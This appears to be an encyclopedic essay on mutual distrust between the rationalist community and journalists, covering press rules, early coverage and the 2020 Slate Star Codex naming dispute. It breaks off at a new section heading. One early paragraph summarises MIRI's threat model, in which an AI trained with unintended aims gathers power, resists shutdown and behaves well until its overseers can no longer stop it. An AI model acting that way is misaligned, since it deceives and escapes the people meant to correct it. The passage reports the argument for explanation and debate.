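# Distrust between the rationalist community and the press, and its effect on coverage of AI risk

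## The rationalist community, the press and the rules each works by

The rationalist community is a loose network of writers, researchers and readers that grew up in the late 2000s around a few blogs, especially LessWrong. Its members try to reason better, which to them means holding more accurate beliefs and acting more effectively on their goals. Many of them have argued from early on that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction, and they wanted engineers, governments and the public to act on the warning. Although news organisations reach far more people than any forum does, for years the advice about reporters that circulated in the community was often to decline the interview.

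Some of the distrust comes from particular quarrels, the worst of which began in 2020, when The New York Times set out to publish the real name of the blogger behind Slate Star Codex. Some comes from differing rules about honesty, since a person can follow the reporters' rules while breaking the rationalists', or the reverse. There is also a wider distrust of the press that has little to do with either. Columbia Journalism Review's *The Trust Issue*, from December 2026, puts public trust in American news media well below its level when the annual polls began, despite a modest rise this year. The same magazine's *Autonomous agents* describes a technology media world "predicated on mutual distrust with journalism". Rationalists in Berkeley may have picked up some of their distrust from people around them.

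### Who the rationalists are

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and decision theory, founded LessWrong in 2009 as an offshoot of an older group blog, Overcoming Bias. LessWrong's core texts are the Sequences, essays he wrote between 2006 and 2009 on probability and systematic errors in human judgement. In 2000, he had founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies how AI might lead to disaster and has recently turned towards policy and public persuasion.

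The community's other centre was Slate Star Codex, a blog that a Bay Area psychiatrist launched in 2013 under the pen name Scott Alexander. Its long posts on medicine, politics and AI attracted people who had never visited LessWrong. Alexander replaced it with Astral Codex Ten in January 2021. The economist Noah Smith reported in his newsletter, Noahpinion, that Alexander's 2020 reader survey received about 8,000 responses, around 40 percent of them from people in the computer industry. Smith thought the community's leading figures, who included a psychiatrist, a podcaster and a philosopher, were peripheral to that industry.

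The community also has a campus in downtown Berkeley, Lighthaven, operated by Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong. It covers about 30,000 square feet and hosts conferences, residencies and visiting researchers. In *Public hands*, an unfriendly dispatch for the Oakland Review of Books, Thornton (2026) describes going to an event there with a friend for "anthropology", the pair's code for doing something disturbing.

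Money and people connect the rationalists to effective altruism and to AI safety circles. Effective altruism is a movement to do the most good with given resources. AI safety circles are the researchers, advocates and funders who work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Effective altruism's funders pay for much AI safety work. Open Philanthropy (2023), a large funder of the movement's causes, recommended $2.96 million in grants to Lightcone over two years.

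These groups overlap but are distinct. Many effective altruists spend their time on global health or farm animals. Many people in AI safety have never posted on LessWrong, and when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a short warning about extinction in 2023, hundreds of professors and company leaders signed it without joining any of these groups. A team of Democratic Party reformers that hired Lightcone to build a website in 2025 even had it print a notice that the contract implied no support for Lightcone's "philosophical views". Reporters new to the subject have to learn these distinctions quickly. In Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*, a writer used to American politics admitted to finding it "quite challenging to make sense of this roiling debate".

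Yudkowsky and MIRI argue that companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at nearly every kind of thinking, and that there is no known reason why human ability should be the limit. Engineers train such a system by rewarding outputs they like, rather than by writing out its aims, so it can earn the rewards while ending up with aims they never intended. Almost any aim is easier to reach with more resources and without interruption, so they argue that a capable system with the wrong aims would have reason to gather power and resist shutdown. If it could also predict its overseers, it might behave well until they could no longer stop it, and they would get no second try. By 2024 MIRI had concluded that extinction is the default outcome of further development. Others accept the outline of the argument but think extinction is far less likely. Some critics doubt that training produces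 stable, long-range aims at all, while others expect weaker systems to fail visibly, early enough for engineers to learn from the failures.

### How reporters work

An editor assigns or approves a story, and the reporter and editor decide its frame, meaning whether to present it as a story about science, money, politics or religion. The people they interview have no say in that decision. Kent explains this to prospective interviewees of the Associated Press, the American news agency, in *What to expect when you’re interviewed by AP*. A reporter may mention some areas of interest beforehand but will not provide a full list of questions or promise to avoid a topic. Anyone who declines to answer can expect the story to report the refusal.

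An editor the source has never met usually writes the headline. According to The Dispatch's *The Writer of This Article Also Wrote This Headline and That’s Rare*, the job generally falls to a section editor or copy editor, a custom from the days when a headline had to fit a fixed column width. Robert Kaiser, a former managing editor of The Washington Post, told the magazine that those layout decisions were often made in the evening, after reporters had gone home. He still favours the arrangement because he fears reporters would oversell their own stories. Online editors worry less about column widths and more about search engines and clicks. Reporters rarely see the headline before publication, according to Columbia Journalism Review. The custom has loosened, though. In The Day's *Is this a good headline?*, a staff writer at the newspaper says that reporters suggest headlines for online stories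 and that editors often keep them.

*The State of Fact-Checking in Science Journalism* (Borel, Sheikh and colleagues, 2018) drew on 301 survey responses and 91 interviews and found two systems of fact-checking. At magazines, a checker who had no part in the reporting compares each claim with the writer's material, line by line, and sometimes calls the sources again. At newspapers, the reporter is responsible for accuracy, editors look for weak claims and gaps in logic, and copy editors may confirm names and figures. Only 34 percent of the outlets used designated checkers. That figure is a rough guide here because the survey mostly left out technology reporting, which produces many of the stories about rationalists. Under either system, an editor may well challenge a storyline, but the subject of the article has no say in which true statements are included.

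Subjects don't normally approve the text either. The Associated Press (2024) forbids it in its statement of news values, and an older version of Kent's advice also bars interviewees from reviewing or editing their quotations, although a reporter may choose to check one. The aim is to protect independence, since a politician who can strike out a clumsy phrase can also strike out an admission. Some outlets have nonetheless allowed sources to approve quotations. Poynter (2016), the journalism institute, recalls that several influential outlets publicly gave up the practice after The New York Times exposed in 2012 how widespread it had become. Science journalism has no settled rule. Borel's team found outlets where checkers read quotations back to sources word for word, and others where checkers could be fired for doing so.

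Papers prefer real names because a name lets readers judge who is speaking and hold that person to account. "We owe it to our readers and viewers to be straight about your identity," Kent tells interviewees. The Associated Press allows an anonymous source only if the source is reliable, knows the facts directly and offers vital information that the reporter cannot get on other terms. A manager must know who the source is, and the story must explain why the source wanted anonymity. The agency also bars pseudonyms, except "established literary names or noms de guerre", which the story must identify as such.

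### What a reporter may print

Everything a source says to a reporter is on the record unless the two agree otherwise beforehand. A source who says "this is off the record" is still on the record until the reporter agrees.

Suppose Mara Lind, an engineer at the AI company Corvane (both invented), tells a reporter, "We skipped two safety tests before the March release, and I think that was reckless."

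| Permission | Rule | What the reporter could print |
|---|---|---|
| On the record | The reporter may quote the source by name. | Mara Lind, an engineer at Corvane, said the company skipped two safety tests before its March release. "I think that was reckless," Lind said. |
| On background | The reporter may use the remark but must attribute it to an unnamed source in agreed words. | Corvane skipped two safety tests before its March release, according to an employee with direct knowledge of the testing. |
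| Off the record | The reporter may not publish the remark on the strength of this conversation, but may confirm it with others. | Nothing from Lind. If a second employee confirms the skipped tests on the record, the reporter may print that employee's account. |

The second version omits the word "reckless" because the Associated Press does not let anonymous sources offer opinions. It also routinely asks for a second source for anonymous material. These rules particularly affect coverage of AI risk. Someone inside a company who knows about skipped tests can provide that information on background, but a researcher's private estimate of the chance of catastrophe is an opinion, and under rules like these it can be published only with the researcher's name.

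The term "off the record" causes the most trouble. According to a textbook page from Oxford University Press, people often say it when they mean "on background", and reporters sometimes treat what they hear as a lead to pursue with other sources. The US State Department's press office holds that reporters may not use the information in any way. NBCU Academy, NBCUniversal's training programme, rules out summaries as well as quotations. Because the definitions differ, it is safer for a source to spell out the intended meaning.

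An embargo, which also requires agreement in advance, gives a reporter material early on the condition that they publish nothing before a set date and hour. The extra time gives a research group's announcement a chance of careful coverage on the day.

### How rationalists think people should argue

The community has no governing body and no official code. The closest thing to a code is Duncan Sabien's LessWrong post *Basics of Rationalist Discourse*. It asks writers to say nothing straightforwardly false, to separate what they observed from what they inferred, to state how confident they are, and to consider at least two hypotheses while the evidence allows. It also asks them to summarize carefully, so that readers can tell what a person said from what it sounded like. Another member answered with *Elements of Rationalist Discourse*, which puts truth-seeking first and warns against "symmetric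 weapons" (methods of persuasion, such as ridicule, that work about as well for false claims as for true ones). Its author expected disagreement about the list.

These ideals lead members to write long texts full of qualifications. Alexander opened some posts with a note on their "epistemic status", meaning how far to trust what followed. Members attach probabilities to forecasts so that others can score them later. Lightcone's appeal for donations in December 2025 ran to almost 15,000 words and included a list of doubts about its own achievements. Lightcone also conceded there that LessWrong has its share of flame wars and tribal behaviour, so the norms are aims that members do not always meet.

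Two other rationalist habits look stranger to outsiders. Many rationalists think repugnant ideas should be heard and refuted, because suppression gives them the appeal of forbidden knowledge. In 2013 Alexander wrote a long, point-by-point rebuttal of neoreaction, an anti-democratic movement whose best-known writer, Curtis Yarvin, believes in racial hierarchy. Critics reply that patient discussion shelters such ideas and makes them respectable. Smith saw no sign in 2021 that Nazi ideas had taken root among rationalists, but he still wrote in Noahpinion that Alexander should have banned the Nazis from the blog's comment section long before. The community also makes an exception for "information hazards", ideas that some members think too dangerous to spread, which weakens any claim that it will discuss everything.

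The other habit is accepting pseudonyms readily. One of the most respected writers on LessWrong goes by Gwern, and Patrick Collison, chief executive of the payments company Stripe, has suggested that Gwern may have had the best record on AI since about 2019. Members judge such a writer on years of arguments and predictions under one stable name, and hardly care whether it is the writer's legal name.

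### Where the rules collide

In 2025 Lightcone built the website for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, Alexander and others. Lightcone's fundraising letter agrees with critics that the scenario's timelines "are too short". A few lines later it says that the project probably helped the world a lot, and that reality will likely look more like *AI 2027* than like any other story of the future its author has seen. If a reporter wrote, "Even the organisation that built the website says the forecast's timelines are too short," a fact-checker would pass the sentence. Many rationalists would call it dishonest, because readers would think that Lightcone had disowned the project.

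The reporter can reasonably reply that praise from a partner is expected, while an admission against interest is news. Every article leaves out nearly everything, and 15,000 words of context would drive readers away. But the reporter cannot appeal to literal truth alone, since the Associated Press also condemns "distortions", and Kent promises interviewees "background that gives the context" for their remarks. Both sides' stated rules therefore reject sentences that are true but misleading. They disagree about how much context is enough and who decides. Rationalists tend to think that the person quoted should recognise the summary as fair. Reporters answer to their readers, and a subject's displeasure may only mean that the story revealed something important. The same dispute arises whenever a researcher gives a 10 percent chance of disaster and the headline mentions the disaster but omits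 the probability.

The rationalist community and the press also offer different remedies to people who feel misrepresented. On LessWrong, they can reply at full length directly beneath the offending post. The subject of a newspaper article can ask for a correction, and the Associated Press tells its staff to correct mistakes quickly and "ungrudgingly", but corrections are for errors, and a complaint about emphasis seldom involves one. An interview is therefore riskier for someone with a complicated view than for someone with a slogan, which gives rationalists a reason to be cautious even if they don't think reporters are malicious.

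The two codes also conflict over offensive ideas. A rationalist may see a thread that refutes a racist argument as an example of the method working. A reporter may reasonably ask who came to read it, who felt welcome afterwards and who stayed away, and the community cannot settle those questions by explaining its intentions.

The written rules on naming people are more flexible than either side's rhetoric suggests. The Associated Press exception for established pen names could plausibly cover a blogger with thousands of readers, provided that the story said the name was a pen name. But editors decide whether to grant the exception, and an editor might equally decide that a writer with influential admirers has become a public figure whom readers are entitled to identify. An editor could make either decision in good faith. For the writer, though, the two outcomes are very different, because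 a newspaper cannot take back a real name once it has published it.

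## First coverage and first grievances, to 2019

The distrust began more than ten years before The New York Times took an interest in Scott Alexander's name. Yudkowsky published his first known grievance before LessWrong existed, in an essay on why power corrupts people. The first time a reporter wrote about him, the result was what he called a "hatchet job", and he was "completely blindsided". He had known that such articles existed but thought they required malice. It had not occurred to him that someone might write one because the cliché was an easy way to fill a few column inches.

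*Seq Rerun Why Does Power Corrupt*, a later LessWrong post, dates the essay containing that passage to 14 October 2008. A reader quoted the passage in 2012 during an argument over a New York newspaper, so it is easy to mistake for a complaint about that newspaper. Yudkowsky named neither the reporter nor the outlet, though one commenter wanted the name so that readers could laugh at the offender. Without it, outsiders cannot compare his account with the article.

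The essay treats journalism as a case of unchecked power, in which the reporter tells one side and the subject can do nothing about it. Yudkowsky wrote his own account of the episode, then realised that he could make the reporter look bad in print and nobody would challenge him. He felt a rush of pleasure at the thought, but resisted it and never sent the account anywhere. He concluded that people corrupted by power are not "evil mutants", a kinder view of reporters than "hatchet job" suggests. He overstated the subject's helplessness, since newspapers correct factual errors and his own blog had readers, but he was closer to right about tone and emphasis. He also said that anyone who had never appeared in a news story was naive to doubt him, which left most readers with no way to check his claim.

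### Kurzweil and the Singularity

MIRI was then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The Singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines smarter than people make technological change too fast for anyone to predict. In June 2010 The New York Times ran a long article about it in the Sunday business section, under the headline "In the Singularity Movement, Humans Are So Yesterday". The article focused on Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expects AI and biotechnology to let people live for centuries. It also covered Singularity University, where executives paid up to $25,000 for a course.

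The LessWrong member who posted the link added that the article "isn't very good". Readers complained that it ran several different ideas together, dwelt on Kurzweil's theories about nutrition, and relied on a critic who, in their view, attacked anything new. One searched the text for "Singularity Institute" and "Yudkowsky" and found neither. The article's focus on Kurzweil left little room for the institute's separate worry that a machine smarter than people might have the wrong aims. But one reader thought it was better than earlier mainstream articles and "written with some respect for the idea".

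Sceptics outside the community thought the newspaper had been much too kind. In Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, the science writer John Horgan called the article an "enormous puff piece" and objected to the suggestion that a belief deserves respect because accomplished people hold it. The New Atlantis largely agreed, and found the article credulous and narrowly confined to Kurzweil and the university. Believers also thought the reporting was narrow. The New Atlantis added that people at a futurist conference at Harvard kept mentioning the article with excitement, simply because it had appeared in the Times. These reactions are hard to reconcile with the idea that the newspaper was hostile.

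The institute had done much to cause the confusion. Its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, put Kurzweil on the same stage as philosophers who worried about AI, and MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page still advertises a front-page article in TIME about the 2010 event. Some LessWrong readers were embarrassed by a Facebook group that asked its members to send "Singularity messages" to friends or strangers at 20:45 on the first day of every month. One of them wrote that "this practically is religion" and thought the institute might have to drop the word "singularity". The institute removed the word from its name in 2013.

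### The New York Observer

The New York Observer's 2012 cover story, *Faith, Hope, and Singularity*, focused on the community's members. Its reporter went to a party held by New York's LessWrong group and described the members' physical affection and polyamory. The article linked to Yudkowsky's dating profile, gave his IQ as 143 and called him "messianic". It also reported that PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel's foundation had given the institute at least $1.1 million, more than four times as much as the next largest donor.

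Readers in Toronto, London and Edinburgh said that the article looked nothing like their own groups. One of them added that it was roughly what a tabloid would write about the Berkeley community, which they said really was different. Others said that the writer mocked people through framing and selected quotations instead of arguing openly. The most serious complaint came from a participant who said that the reporter had talked to guests at a private party without disclosing the assignment, although the hosts had announced the party on a semi-public mailing list. If so, the guests could not have asked to speak on background or off the record, because they did not know they were talking to a reporter. This is one person's allegation, and the thread does not include the reporter's side.

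Many members thought the article could have been harsher. One called it "exceptionally nice for a hit piece on us by a gossip rag", and another pointed out that almost nothing in it was false. A third was pleased that it had made the community seem risqué rather than mad. At least one person joined LessWrong after reading it. One commenter suggested that he could see through the distortion to what had really happened. Another participant answered that only people who have been in the news understand how bad the distortion is, and the first replied that he had been in the news, unpleasantly, and still held his view.

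Some of the anger was aimed at the community's own leaders. A donor who had recently given the institute a substantial sum complained that Yudkowsky discussed his relationships in semi-official places, including the author's notes to his popular Harry Potter fan fiction. The donor wanted to buy a reduction in AI risk, "not fund a phyg". ("Phyg" is "cult" with each letter moved thirteen places along the alphabet. Members used this spelling so that search engines would not connect the word with the site.) Others liked having a leader who did not tailor every remark to potential supporters, and argued that his openness showed he had nothing to hide.

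Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, removed the link to the article from the site's post about it. He called the piece tabloid reporting and said the site's policy was not to reward trolling, by reporters or anyone else, with publicity or a higher Google ranking. He said the member who had written the post could restore the link, but asked him not to. Readers asked where this policy was written down. A hostile commenter called the explanation a pathetic excuse and compared the institute to Scientology, which hides its inner levels from ordinary followers. The same commenter thought the disclosure about Thiel's money was more important than anything about sex. The member eventually restored the link with a "nofollow" tag, which tells search engines not to count it as a recommendation. That met Yudkowsky's stated concern, but by then much of the discussion had been about whether he was suppressing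 criticism.

### The 2012 Summit

That October The Verge, a technology site, covered the Singularity Summit under a headline that began "Rapture of the nerds". The writer found the people there intellectually curious and did not come away with the impression of "some kind of apocalyptic cult", but thought the institute used fear to raise money. A LessWrong reader predicted that within a week people would remember the word "cult" but not that the writer had rejected it. The same reader disliked that the article quoted a first-time attendee who called Kurzweil's entrance "a Jesus moment", because one stranger's remark now tied the whole subject to religion. Reporters were still making the comparison in 2025 and 2026.

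Readers disagreed about the article's accuracy. One noticed no factual errors and thought that, by the standards of the media, this might make it an incredible article. Another replied that "multiple quotes were manufactured and misattributed". This charge is much more serious than most of the others in these threads, because inventing a quotation would break any newsroom's rules, while framing a subject unflatteringly would not. It is also among the least documented, and it can't be given much weight without a recording or a named person who denies having said the quoted words.

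Mic's *Human Immortality*, a report from the same conference, was also sceptical, but for political reasons. Its writer asked Laura Deming, an 18-year-old who researched ageing, whether life-extending treatments would mostly benefit the rich, and Deming seemed "genuinely confused" by the question. The two reports focused on faith and inequality respectively, rather than on the institute's own subject, which was how to keep a very capable machine under control.

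### Roko's basilisk

The early episode that did the most lasting harm to the community's reputation was an argument that most of its members rejected. In 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko argued that a sufficiently powerful AI might have an incentive to torture people who had imagined it but had not helped to create it. The threat could only influence people who knew of it, so reading the argument would supposedly put the reader in danger. The argument became known as Roko's basilisk, after the mythical reptile that kills with a glance. *Roko's basilisk*, the community's reference page, records the main objection that such an AI would have no real reason to follow through, because once it exists, torturing anyone cannot change what they did beforehand.

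Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the topic for about five years. He later wrote that he had acted "very foolishly". He said that he had never believed the argument, but that he was shocked Roko would publish an idea Roko himself thought harmed its readers, and that he could not rule out a version that worked. Outsiders saw a website censor an idea as too dangerous to read, and many concluded that its members believed the argument.

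The story changed as it passed from writer to writer. Roko had reported that one person at the institute was worried enough to have terrible nightmares. By 2012 the Observer was repeating a rumour that a reader had suffered a nervous breakdown. In July 2014 David Auerbach wrote in Slate that LessWrong's users were "freaked out" by the basilisk, and suggested that believing in it might be a "referendum on autism". Business Insider concluded that people had better help the robots. Roko had drawn the opposite conclusion, that the argument counted against building that kind of AI at all. When another user remarked that such threats would send a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates, Roko said he was on the side of the mob.

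Slate's description had some basis. A contributor to RationalWiki, a sceptics' website, said he wrote a critical article about the basilisk because LessWrong readers kept emailing him, worried about an idea they knew was silly but could not discuss on the site. One member guessed that fewer than ten people believed the argument, but that more avoided it just in case because of how Yudkowsky had reacted. Some readers were frightened, but journalists wrote as if they were typical, and the ban kept other readers from disputing this on LessWrong.

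### Pictures of robots

AI risk reached a much larger audience in 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* and Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race. Researchers were worried about a very capable system with the wrong aims, which would need no hatred and no body beyond an internet connection. Editors often illustrated the subject with a menacing robot. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, complained that these pictures summed up what researchers were *not* worried about, which was machines becoming conscious, turning evil and attacking with metal bodies. He was giving his impression of the coverage and offered no count.

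A robot picture like that makes the argument easier to dismiss, because readers who know that today's robots fall over can stop worrying. But editors could hardly be blamed for choosing one, since a badly chosen objective can't be photographed and people on the institute's side had used the same imagery. The Independent's *Revenge of the nerds* quotes Michael Vassar, then the Singularity Institute's president, as saying that either you and everyone you love will be "killed by robots" or you will live forever.

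### The argument for keeping quiet

Around 2017 effective altruists set out a reason to avoid mass media that would apply even if reporters were fair and careful. Kerry Vaughan of the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations, called it the fidelity model. Fidelity here means how accurately an idea survives as it spreads. Vaughan judged a medium by how many ideas it could convey and in what depth, whether people met the ideas in a setting that encouraged thought, and whether the speaker got enough feedback to correct misunderstandings. A news article does much worse than a long conversation on all of these. Each retelling drops a few qualifications, until a simpler idea that resembles the original spreads in its place.

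80,000 Hours, an effective altruist charity that gives career advice, attracted early press attention with "earning to give", the suggestion that some people should take highly paid jobs and donate much of the income. It later said it had been a mistake to let itself become so closely associated with the idea, because many people still thought this was its main advice long after it had begun recommending other careers to most of its readers.

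In the same year Stefan Schubert and Ben Garfinkel argued that, under great uncertainty, a movement should often delay decisions that are hard to reverse, such as growing large or taking on an openly political identity. The argument also applies well to publicity, because a group can wait to speak publicly but cannot redo a bad first impression.

Advocates of silence assume that nobody else will speak in the meantime, which is the weak point in their argument. The Times published its 2010 article apparently without consulting the Singularity Institute. The basilisk is an even harder case for them, since LessWrong's users said little about it for years and RationalWiki and Slate explained it instead. But the guests at the New York party talked freely and regretted it. Whether silence helps depends largely on whether the story would exist without the group's help. An obscure circle of friends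 in 2012 could perhaps have avoided a cover story by being more careful about whom it invited. By 2015 Hawking had made AI risk a news subject, and researchers who declined interviews were mostly leaving others to explain it.

Access sometimes worked out well, too. Tom Chivers, a British science journalist, interviewed rationalists in California and elsewhere for *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019). The title comes from Yudkowsky's line that an AI need not hate people to find another use for their atoms. The book covers embarrassing material, including the cult accusation, polyamory, the basilisk and neoreaction, which TechCrunch had linked to the community in 2013. But it also explains the case for worrying about AI at length and with sympathy, and both reviewers and rationalists received it well.

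Chivers's book is good evidence against the belief that journalists cannot be fair to rationalists. It is weaker evidence against Vaughan, because a book has room for qualifications that a news story leaves out. Magazine articles are a closer test, and their record is mixed. In 2016 The New York Times Magazine described CFAR, a Berkeley group that teaches rationality workshops and shared an office with MIRI. The article mentioned that Yudkowsky had written openly about polyamory and at length about an AI that might end civilisation, then continued, "Despite this, CFAR's sessions have become popular." A LessWrong reader thought the description was fair except for "despite this".

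## The dispute over a blogger's real name, 2020

In June 2020 Cade Metz, a technology reporter at The New York Times, was interviewing people for an article about the blog Slate Star Codex and its readers. A reader of the blog had suggested the article to him. Around the middle of the month he reached the blog's author, Scott Alexander. Alexander (2020) told his readers the following week that Metz had proposed a "mostly positive" piece about an interesting gathering place for people in technology that had been ahead of others on some aspects of COVID-19. Alexander had warned about the virus early and recommended face masks before that was standard advice.

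Many rationalists still expected a hostile article. According to the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, they discussed it online and in a Zoom meeting, and some feared that Metz only seemed friendly. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas and a friend of Alexander's, recalled in *Pseudonymity as a trivial concession to genius* that he told Alexander and others that Metz meant well and that everyone should talk to him openly. Aaronson knew Metz from an earlier story on quantum computing and had just spent a couple of hours on the phone with him.

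Metz and Alexander never got as far as discussing the blog. "Scott Alexander" is the blogger's real first and middle name, and he had tried to keep his surname secret. Alexander began by asking whether the article would include his surname. Metz checked with his editor, then said that the article could not run without his real name. Alexander told the Free Beacon that Metz had said he was really sorry, "and I believe him". The farewell post at first included a less sympathetic exchange, in which Metz answered Alexander's fears for his safety with "I have enemies too." Keys reports in *Popular science blog closes after New York Times journalist threatens to blow anonymity* that Alexander removed that line the next day.

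Alexander told the Times that he would delete the blog unless the paper promised not to name him, and he gave it no more than a day to answer. On the evening of Monday 22 June he replaced all 1,557 posts with one whose headline accused the newspaper of endangering him. He wrote in it that "if there's no blog, there's no story". He later compared the decision to a move in a repeated game, where a player may accept a loss to change how an opponent behaves. He also apologised for the deadline, which he thought must have looked like "a bizarre ultimatum". He had feared that the Times would publish while he waited.

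The deletion drew far more attention to Alexander than the blog had. When he returned in January 2021 with the Astral Codex Ten post *Still Alive*, he wrote that 513,000 people had read his complaint and 7,500 had signed a petition asking the Times not to print his name. His supporters included the psychologist Steven Pinker and the investor Paul Graham. Two forecasting sites opened markets on whether the newspaper would print the name. Readers also cancelled their subscriptions, so many, according to Alexander, that customer service agents began asking callers, "Is this about that blog thing?" He never had a count, and a month later he wrote "hundreds (thousands?)". The Times said only that it did not comment on what it might publish, and that its goal when reporting on influential people was to give readers "all the accurate and relevant information we can".

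The newspaper's staff argued about the decision in a chat channel with more than 2,000 members. The Daily Beast's *The Latest Squabble Inside The New York Times* reports that the objections came mostly from people in technology and product jobs, one of whom warned the customer care department about a possible "spike in cancellations". Other employees answered that the paper was not "doxxing" anyone, because that word implies exposing people in order to get them harassed. Tensions in the channel were already high after a staff revolt over a senator's opinion column forced out the opinion editor earlier that month.

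### The argument over the name

Alexander's first reason for keeping his name private was his patients. Psychiatrists learn to be blank slates, so that patients can project their own conflicts onto them. One of Alexander's teachers took home a photograph of his own children after a patient asked about it, and never displayed anything personal in his office again. A patient who found Slate Star Codex could read Alexander's daily thoughts on everything, including psychiatry. Aaronson supported Alexander but was not convinced by this reason. He wrote that the world has plenty of psychiatrists whose patients know nothing about them, and that some people might seek out one whose writing showed sympathy for their condition. One of Aaronson's readers replied that Alexander already had patients of every political persuasion, and that they had not chosen him for his opinions.

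His second reason was his job. In the early 2010s he had blogged under his full name, and an interviewer for a psychiatry post asked whether having a blog at all was irresponsible. He got no training place that year. He then deleted the blog, started again under the pen name and was hired the next year. His third reason was safety. He had received death threats, and someone had contacted his clinic posing as a dissatisfied patient to get him fired. He also feared "swatting", in which a caller reports a fake emergency so that armed police raid the victim's home.

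"I don't think I had particularly strong arguments on any of these points," he later wrote on Astral Codex Ten. He said he did not take the people threatening him very seriously and could probably have found another job. Anonymity let him feel "safe and comfortable", but he doubted that it was keeping him alive, and he felt bad about having recruited thousands of people to a cause on what might look like false pretences. By then he argued instead that he should not have had to prove any harm, because people start with a right to anonymity and a newspaper needs a real public interest to override it.

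The Times made no detailed case in public in 2020. Metz supplied one in March 2024, in a conversation with a rationalist blogger that ZMD published, heavily edited for clarity, in *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Slate Star Codex*. It amounts to four steps:

1. Slate Star Codex was influential, so its author was worth an article.
2. Once a person is worth an article, the newspaper withholds facts about that person only for a really good reason, such as real danger or a war zone.
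3. The ethics of psychiatry were not such a reason. They were "his issue, not mine", because Alexander had chosen to become a very popular blogger.
4. Finding the name took Metz "less than five minutes", and a newspaper that leaves out obvious facts stops serving its purpose.

The blog's influence is hard to dispute. It had roughly 20,000 visits a day, and some powerful people in technology read it. Metz added that Alexander's influence became "super clear" after he deleted the blog, so some of the evidence for treating him as a public figure came from his protest against being treated as one. Alexander replied that nobody sets out to become influential. A graduate student's posts gain readers gradually, and he did not see why the student should lose a protection along the way. Journalists who wrote to him that year disagreed, reminding him that reporters have always tried to identify people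 such as Deep Throat, the Watergate source, and Satoshi Nakamoto, the inventor of Bitcoin.

The third step is the weakest. Alexander chose to run a blog alongside a medical practice, but his patients, whom he said the article would harm, did not make that choice. Calling the problem Alexander's own issue doesn't address the harm to them. Metz could have argued that the harm was small or, as one commenter on the interview suggested, that patients had an interest in knowing what their psychiatrist believed.

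Most of the disagreement is over the second step, the choice of default, which decides the outcome when the arguments on both sides are modest. Alexander loses if facts are included by default, because he admitted he lacked proof, and the Times loses if anonymity is the default, because it never explained what readers would learn from his surname. Alexander did not object to being described as a psychiatrist in his thirties living in Oakland. Jackson (2020), in *Why is the New York Times threatening to reveal blogger Scott Alexander's true identity?*, pointed out that the name might be essential to the story, and that outsiders had only Alexander's word that it was not, but he found it difficult to see how it could be. The law did not help either side. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, *Robby Soave on the New York Times / Slate Star Codex Controversy*, observed that naming him would have been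 legal and that "doxxing" has no clear definition.

### Who could find the name

Metz was right that a determined reader could identify Alexander, who admitted that his security was terrible. Jackson, writing in the New Statesman, found his real name in about 30 minutes and thought many people would need no more than five. One of Aaronson's readers claimed to have found it in under 60 seconds.

But all these people started from the blog and looked for the surname. A patient would start from the surname, probably with "Dr" in front of it and no middle name, and would have to find the blog. Alexander had prepared for that search when he adopted the pen name, by leaving some older material online under his full name so that casual searchers would find it instead of the blog. He believed that this had kept his employers and patients from finding Slate Star Codex at once. Three of Aaronson's readers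 tried to check. One said that the real name led immediately to the blog, another said that it did not, and a third found that a patient's likely search produced few results connecting the two. These searches are weak evidence, because there were only three, by strangers, and they were made after the story had broken, when people were already looking for the name. Still, an article in the Times would almost certainly have put the connection near the top of any search for the doctor's name. Metz's five-minute search shows that the surname was easy to get, but it does little to answer the worry about patients.

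The argument from safety is weaker because whoever contacted the clinic had already found the blogger's name, as had the trolls who used it to taunt him. The pen name no longer gave much protection against enemies willing to make an effort, although an article in a national newspaper could have made him many new ones. Leaving his surname out of the article might not have kept it private. One of Aaronson's readers predicted that somebody would soon find it and post it on Twitter.

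### Other people's pen names

Metz had told Alexander that using real names was Times policy and that he could not change it. Critics quickly found exceptions. The Free Beacon listed a profile of the left-wing podcast Chapo Trap House, published that February, which called one host by the pseudonym Virgil Texas. In 2017 the newspaper had quoted Tom Tango, a baseball analyst known publicly only by that name. In 2015 it had granted anonymity to a woman "because she has always wanted to be an anonymous source". A Slate Star Codex regular known as "bean" said that Metz had readily agreed to use that pseudonym in the same article.

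Several of these people were sources, though, while Alexander was the subject. As Jackson noted, newspapers write strict anonymity rules mainly for people who comment on somebody else's affairs, since anonymous sources can spin or accuse without consequences. Those rules fit the subject of a profile badly, so they were a poor reason for naming Alexander. But an exception for a quoted baseball analyst is also a poor precedent for a profile. Virgil Texas is the closest parallel, but he was one member of a group. Aaronson offered the artist Banksy as another, until a reader reminded him that the Times had reported in 2016 on scientists who said they had identified Banksy.

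The exceptions show that the rule was not absolute. The newspaper's standards editor, Philip Corbett, had written in 2017 that "no set of guidelines can cover every situation" and that editors had to balance privacy against telling readers what they knew. Four Times journalists wrote to Alexander to explain the policy, and each gave a different explanation, ranging from the reporter was following the rules to he was flagrantly breaking them. In 2024 Metz described "countless discussions" that ended in a decision, which sounds more like a judgement than a rule, though the discussions may have come after the deletion. Alexander's best guess in January 2021 was that such a guideline existed, that some departments followed it more slavishly than others, and that he had been unlucky in his editor.

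That explanation does not require malice, and the timing supports it. Some readers suspected revenge for a post of 4 June in which Alexander had attacked paywalls on news sites, but another reader noted that Metz had interviewed the rationalist writer Jacob Falkovich on 1 June, before the post appeared. Alexander himself told his supporters, "your conspiracy theories are false." But he heard that after the deletion the Times began seeking out people who disliked him and asking leading questions. His contacts in the news business thought the reason might be innocent, since a reporter who sees a man delete his life's work may well wonder what he is hiding. They also suggested a less innocent reason, that the friendly interviews had come first to put him at ease.

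### Silicon Valley takes up the cause

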